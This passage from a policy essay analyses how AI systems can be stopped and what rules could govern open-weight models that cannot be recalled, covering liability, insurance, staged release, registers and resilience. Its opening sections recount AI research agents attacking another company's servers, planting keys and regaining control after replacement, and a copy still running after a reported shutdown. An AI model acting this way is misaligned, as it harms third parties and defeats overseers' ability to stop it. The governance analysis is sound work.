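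The consequences were mild largely because the order to stop Fable 5 came after only three days of use. An order after two years, when the system might have been answering emergency calls, would have been far more disruptive. Defense Department staff had depended on Claude for longer, and the president gave them six months to replace it.

Nobody tried to make the withdrawal permanent. Anthropic kept the weights and worked throughout to bring the models back. It is also unclear whether the order kept the disputed ability from anyone. One of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not affect because it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

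Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to remove an intruder from its own computers, and OpenAI needed none to end its own tests. Governments got involved afterwards. The attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stopping the tests would have caused little disruption, because no customer depended on them. On June 27, OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop a run, and its staff chose not to. In Perez's terms, a stop was available but not used. A law requiring an off switch would not have helped, since OpenAI already had one.

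At OpenAI, the condition that failed was location. For more than a week, the company did not know that its own agents were attacking somebody else. Then, after it reported that it had shut down all work with the research models, another version was found still in use. Both failures happened inside one company, on its own servers, during an emergency that involved its senior leaders. A developer may therefore be sincerely mistaken when it tells a regulator that it has stopped every copy of a model.

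These measures also did not last. Replacing the captured server on July 6 kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Stopping those agents also did not remove the keys they had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found the keys and used them to regain control of the server.

Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing where the attack came from, but it could protect only its own systems. The agents came from a company that controlled both the models and the servers they ran on, and that company came forward once it understood what had happened. On July 16 Hugging Face still thought it possible that the attacker was using an open-weight model. If so, it could have removed the intruder in the same way, but there might have been no developer able to stop the agents from moving on to another victim.

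## Rules proposed for systems that cannot be recalled

Suppose 1,000 copies of Deskhand are running and a fault in the model makes each cause $100 of harm a day, for a daily total of $100,000. If Northgate hosts every copy and stops them after three days, the harm totals $300,000.

Now suppose that Northgate has published the weights and cannot stop the copies, so they disappear only as people lose interest in them. If half of the remaining copies vanish each year, the daily decay rate is ln 2 / 365. Dividing the first day's harm by that rate gives the total:

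1,000 × $100 × 365 / ln 2 ≈ $52.7 million

The fault is the same and the number of copies never grows, but the harm is about 175 times as large. These figures are only an illustration, and a real model could fade faster or more slowly.

### How much care a release deserves

American courts often judge carelessness by a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

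B < P × L

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) states the same idea in economic terms. The efficient level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss.

Suppose a test before release would cost Northgate $1.5 million and cut the chance of the fault from 10 to 5 percent. If Northgate can stop every copy in three days, the test prevents an expected loss of $15,000 (5 percent of $300,000), so it is a waste of money. If nobody can stop the copies, the test prevents an expected loss of $2.63 million, so it is well worth the money. A court that wrongly assumed Northgate could switch Deskhand off would therefore excuse the company for skipping a test it should have run.

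### When the developer cannot pay

A company with only $20 million cannot pay $52.7 million. Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*. Shavell showed that a judgment-proof defendant takes too little care, because it treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. The table compares the expected costs of running and skipping the test if Northgate were a start-up with $20 million.

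| Whose costs | Skip the test | Run the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate and its victims together | $5.27 million | $4.13 million | Run it |
| Northgate, if it must pay for all harm | $2.00 million | $2.43 million | Skip it |
| Northgate, if it must pay only when careless | $2.00 million | $1.50 million | Run it |

The second row describes strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. If Northgate skips the test, it has a 10 percent chance of losing $20 million. If it runs the test, it spends $1.5 million and has a 5 percent chance of losing the remaining $18.5 million. Testing is therefore worse for Northgate, although it is better for everyone together.

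The third row, for negligence, shows why Shavell found the problem less severe under that rule. Northgate has a stronger reason to run the test because doing so frees it from all liability. This advantage depends on the court knowing that a careful developer would have run the test. It also disappears if the developer is poor enough. With only $10 million, Northgate would skip the test under either rule.

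A judgment-proof developer also has little reason to pursue the surviving copies. If Northgate could persuade users to delete Deskhand twice as fast, the harm would fall to $26.3 million. Northgate would still lose everything it had, so it would gain nothing from the effort.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies would go bankrupt if they faced a $20 billion liability. He chose that figure because it was roughly the most commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay, but smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money, and both have grown a great deal since he wrote.

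Several proposals try to reduce the harm without relying on a complete shutdown. They deal with the five conditions for a shutdown in different ways.

| Proposal | How it deals with the five conditions | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before publication | Acts while location, reach and permanence still hold | Authority to delay a release |
| Liability and insurance | Replaces the authority to order a stop with a price for causing harm | Someone who can pay |
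| More stopping points | Extends authority and reach to cloud and hosting companies | Companies that know what they are running |
| Fallbacks | Make the consequences of a stop bearable | Spare staff, records and manual controls |
| Revocable credentials | Replace location and reach, because nobody has to find the copy | Banks, shops and others that check |
| Resilience | Needs none of the five | Money spent before the harm occurs |

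### Checks before publication

Northgate can still change its mind until it publishes Deskhand's weights. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado argues that any required evaluation of an open-weight model should happen before release. Tse and colleagues would hold back an open-weight model at a lower level of danger than a hosted one, since a host can catch some misuse after launch. They would consider what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people would run it and how well society could cope.

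The checks must cover what other people could turn the model into. Casper and colleagues recommend tampering evaluations, in which testers modify a model as a criminal might, then measure what it can do. Some precautions during training take few resources compared with the possible loss. They describe a filtering method that removed dangerous material from the training data using less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. But it also discarded many harmless documents, and filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics.

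They also discuss *staged release*, in which a developer gives people partial access before publishing the weights. Northgate could first offer Deskhand only on its own servers, watch for unexpected uses, and cancel publication if it found a serious problem. Giving the weights to selected researchers would be a riskier intermediate stage because the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did.

Delaying the publication of model weights would also delay the research that depends on them. Tse and colleagues add that outside testers can attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use. Publication also spreads control of AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. A regulator with a veto over publication could entrench the companies that sell hosted models.

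Supporters of checks can partly answer this objection by limiting the checks to the most capable models and giving researchers early access. That would let much of the research continue, but it would do less to reduce the concentration of power, because researchers would need the developer's permission.

A national rule also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing an equally dangerous model. Maldonado would therefore require the US government, before restricting a hosted American model, to show that the ability in question is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. This test is also useful before blocking a model's publication, but if it decided every case, the least careful developer in the world would set the standard for everyone else.

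### The precedent of modified organisms

The European Union already requires permission under Directive 2001/18/EC to deliberately release genetically modified organisms, such as crops, because their release may also be impossible to reverse. According to the directive's preamble, these organisms can reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects on the environment.

A developer needs consent before a field trial and again before selling the organism, and must assess the risks to health and the environment each time. Containment is supposed to loosen step by step, and only if the results of one step show that the next is safe. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years before it must be renewed, and the developer must monitor the organism during that time.

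This is a good example for AI to follow in one respect, because the main decision comes before release and does not depend on anyone being able to recover what escapes. But a field trial puts a limited number of plants in a known place, whereas even the first download of an AI model is a complete copy. The closest equivalent to a field trial is hosted access, which shows how people use a model but not what they would do after altering its weights.

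Plants also spread only where they can grow, and they can't be sent over the internet. When the consent for a modified seed expires, its producer must stop selling it, and farmers who buy new seed each year will run out. If consent to publish Deskhand expired, Northgate would have to delete its download page, but existing copies would work as well as before.

The directive also shows how much a cautious system can discourage. For more than a decade, farmers in the EU have grown only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. This is partly due to public opposition and national bans, not just the authorisation procedure. Still, such a slow procedure would suit AI models poorly, because developers replace them every few months.

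### Strict liability and damages for near misses

The American law professor Gabriel Weil would rely mainly on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. Victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Developers would also have a reason to look for new safety measures, whereas negligence law expects them only to use established ones.

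The start-up's choice to skip the test shows that strict liability does not solve the problem of harm too large to pay for. Weil proposes charging developers for a risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million in *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation.

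On these figures, the developer pays for the whole risk only if a near miss is certain to occur. If one in ten such systems had a near miss, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the court multiplied the award. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if developers expect few warning incidents. The proposal also needs a defendant that can pay, and the start-up with $20 million could not pay for either a $2 billion award or the catastrophe.

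Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. He also expects courts' estimates to vary so widely that developers might get more value from good lawyers than from safety research. Weil acknowledges the legal barriers but thinks legislators could remove some of them. He replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. That is a fair answer, but juries could still disagree. If a second jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent, the same accident would cost the developer $200 million instead of $2 billion.

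Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger in a comment on his summary of the proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would base the damages largely on whether preventing the smaller harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. This is the right principle, but it gives the jury an even harder question to answer.

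Strict liability could be especially hard on open research. A university that published a useful model would owe damages for its misuse but earn nothing from the people it helped, so it might keep the model private even if publication would do more good than harm. Weil would rather subsidise useful AI development than let developers avoid paying for harm, but this would solve the university's problem only if it received the subsidy.

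Weil also describes limits on what liability can do about published weights. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open models, but not if Chinese developers learned from the model and the added competition led OpenAI to release something unsafe. He concludes that some direct regulation of open releases may be necessary. Liability is also harder to enforce against foreign developers, because an American court cannot easily collect damages in China. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts it is feasible.

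### Compulsory insurance, bonds and fees

Insurance could make a small developer take account of harm that it could never afford to compensate. The start-up would not buy full cover voluntarily, because a fair premium for $52.7 million of cover would be $5.27 million without the test. Its own expected loss is only $2 million, since it has only $20 million to lose. Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory and require more cover for more dangerous models.

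If the law required full cover, running the test would cut the premium by $2.63 million, more than the test costs, so the start-up would run it. This works only if the insurer can check whether the test was run. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that insurance can make matters worse if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is, because the premium is then the same whether or not the customer takes care, and the customer has less of its own money at risk.

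Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, found that existing policies almost certainly exclude several kinds of catastrophe, including failures of critical infrastructure. He proposes requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, since ordinary policies already cover most small accidents. The mandate would encourage the largest developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others, because a disaster at one would cost them all money. A developer could not satisfy the mandate by setting up its own insurer.

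Insurers may refuse to cover AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law left makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. If the same happened with AI, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. Weil accepts that result for a developer that can convince neither an insurer nor its investors that its system is worth the risk. This is reasonable for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but less so if insurers simply don't understand a new technology. The vaccine case shows that insurers can abandon products that save lives.

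Under a bond requirement, which would not need an insurer, Northgate would deposit money before releasing Deskhand, and victims could claim against the deposit. With a one-year half-life, about 97 percent of the harm would occur within five years, so the state would have to hold the money for at least that long. Shavell analysed a similar rule, which lets people take part in a risky activity only if they own enough to pay for some of the harm. Because the rule keeps out some people whose activity would do more good than harm, the best requirement in his model is always lower than the full harm.

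In 2024, Trout proposed that the US government charge developers a fee for each large training run to account for the risk of catastrophes that no insurer or bond could cover. The fee would depend on the risk estimated in a regular survey of developers and independent experts. To encourage honest answers, the survey would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. The government could leave out a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

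Developers would pay the fee before any harm occurred, so it could influence them even if a catastrophe would leave nobody able to pay. But developers could collude to report low risks, and Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. A government also cannot charge a developer in a country that does not cooperate.

### More places to stop a system

Even when nobody can stop every copy, the authorities may be able to stop those that do the most harm. Perez proposes that everyone who controls part of an agent's operation be required to keep a working means of stopping it. They would agree on a plan before the agent went into use. The worldwide effort against Conficker depended on volunteers, and Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

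He would also let the agency that oversees AI give emergency orders to cloud companies, model-hosting sites and the services that connect agents to their tools. This power, like the one British MPs proposed, would not depend on the developer's help. The agency could also use it against a stolen copy that a criminal ran privately, if someone had traced the copy to a data centre, but neither power would work against a small model on a criminal's own laptop.

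Perez also discusses processors that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Nobody would have to find a dangerous copy, because the processor running it would stop by default. The check would still work if the processor were exported, which could extend a state's reach beyond its borders. But processors already in use have no such check, and an owner who learned how to disable it could keep using the processor.

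These powers would concentrate control in whoever held the switch. A government that could refuse to renew authorisations might turn off a newspaper's computers or those of an allied country. Perez's safeguards for emergency orders, which include written reasons, a short time limit, conditions for restarting and prompt review, would make abuse harder in a country with independent courts. They suit expiring authorisations less well, because an official could cause a shutdown by doing nothing, leaving no order to challenge. A law that allowed processors with expiring authorisations would need to treat a refusal to renew as a decision the owner could appeal.

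Some stops will still fail, and others will interrupt services that people need. For both cases, Perez proposes fallbacks that do not depend on the AI system:

- Machines controlled by an agent would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use without a password.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum level of service during an interruption.
- Certain actions would take effect only after a delay, so that someone could cancel them.
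- Organisations would keep copies of essential records where the agent could not change them.

The second measure would require the gas supplier to keep trained operators on call, and the third might hold the furniture shop's large refunds for a day. These measures cost money every year, even if no stop ever happens, and a delay can itself be dangerous. Perez would delay only actions that could cause enough harm to justify the wait, and would make exceptions for emergencies. The required level of service would also vary by sector, with less preparation required of a furniture shop than of a hospital.

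### Credentials that others can refuse

A running agent can do less harm if nobody will deal with it. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should refuse any agent that is not on their proposed register. If a stolen copy of Deskhand tried to make a payment, the bank would ask for its credential, find none and refuse the transaction, even if nobody knew where the copy was running.

In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2023) proposed a related system in which governments would register the most capable AI models and make it illegal to sell, buy or give away the use of an unregistered one. Removing a model from the register would cut it off from lawful customers. Hadfield compares this with the way employers check work permits and banks check their customers. The government sets the rule, but thousands of private compliance departments do most of the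 enforcement.

Even with registration, criminals would trade with one another, and an agent might use a stolen credential or pretend to be a person. Hadfield accepts that people will cheat, but argues that registration would still discourage legitimate investment in unregistered models and give prosecutors an offence to charge. The effect on investment would matter for a company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a new model, but much less for someone who already had the weights.

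Refusal also does not stop an agent that needs nobody's cooperation, such as one that tells its user how to make a poison. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework as one of its limits.

A register could influence some foreign developers, because a country can keep unregistered models out of its market. Hadfield hopes that developers would comply to gain access to large markets, as makers of other products do. This is plausible for a company that wants American customers, but a developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose.

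The register's operator would also have great power over lawful businesses. One wrong entry could stop a company's agents from paying suppliers or answering customers. Appeals and time limits would reduce this danger, and separate registers in different countries would keep one mistake from spreading everywhere. Blycha and colleagues leave open how the register should be governed, but this needs to be settled before banks start refusing everyone who isn't on it.

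### Defences that work against any copy

The harm from Deskhand depends on how many copies exist, how long they last and how much damage each does. Resilience reduces the damage each copy does. If banks and customers blocked most of the fault's effects from the first day, cutting each copy's harm from $100 to $10 a day, the total would fall from $52.7 million to $5.27 million without anyone deleting a copy.

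Of these proposals, fixing vulnerable software depends least on who released a model or where they live. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer whether the model used to attack it is American, Chinese or stolen. This approach also does not require anyone to restrict open research.

But resilience can shift the cost of safety from developers to the public. If the possible loss fell to $5.27 million, Northgate's test would prevent an expected loss of only about $263,000, and the Hand formula would no longer require the company to spend $1.5 million on it. That is a good result if the defences cost less than the test, but hospitals and banks would be paying for a risk that Northgate created. Fees on developers could cover some of that cost. Trout would spend revenue from his proposed fee on AI safety research, and a government could use part of it to help hospitals replace old software.

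Defences also take time, and some harms spread faster than people can prepare for them. A software company may be able to fix a fault within days, but its users can take years to install the fix, as happened with Log4j. Developing a vaccine against a new disease and giving it to enough people takes months at best. If a model could help someone create such a disease, the decision whether to publish its weights matters far more than anything a government could do afterwards.
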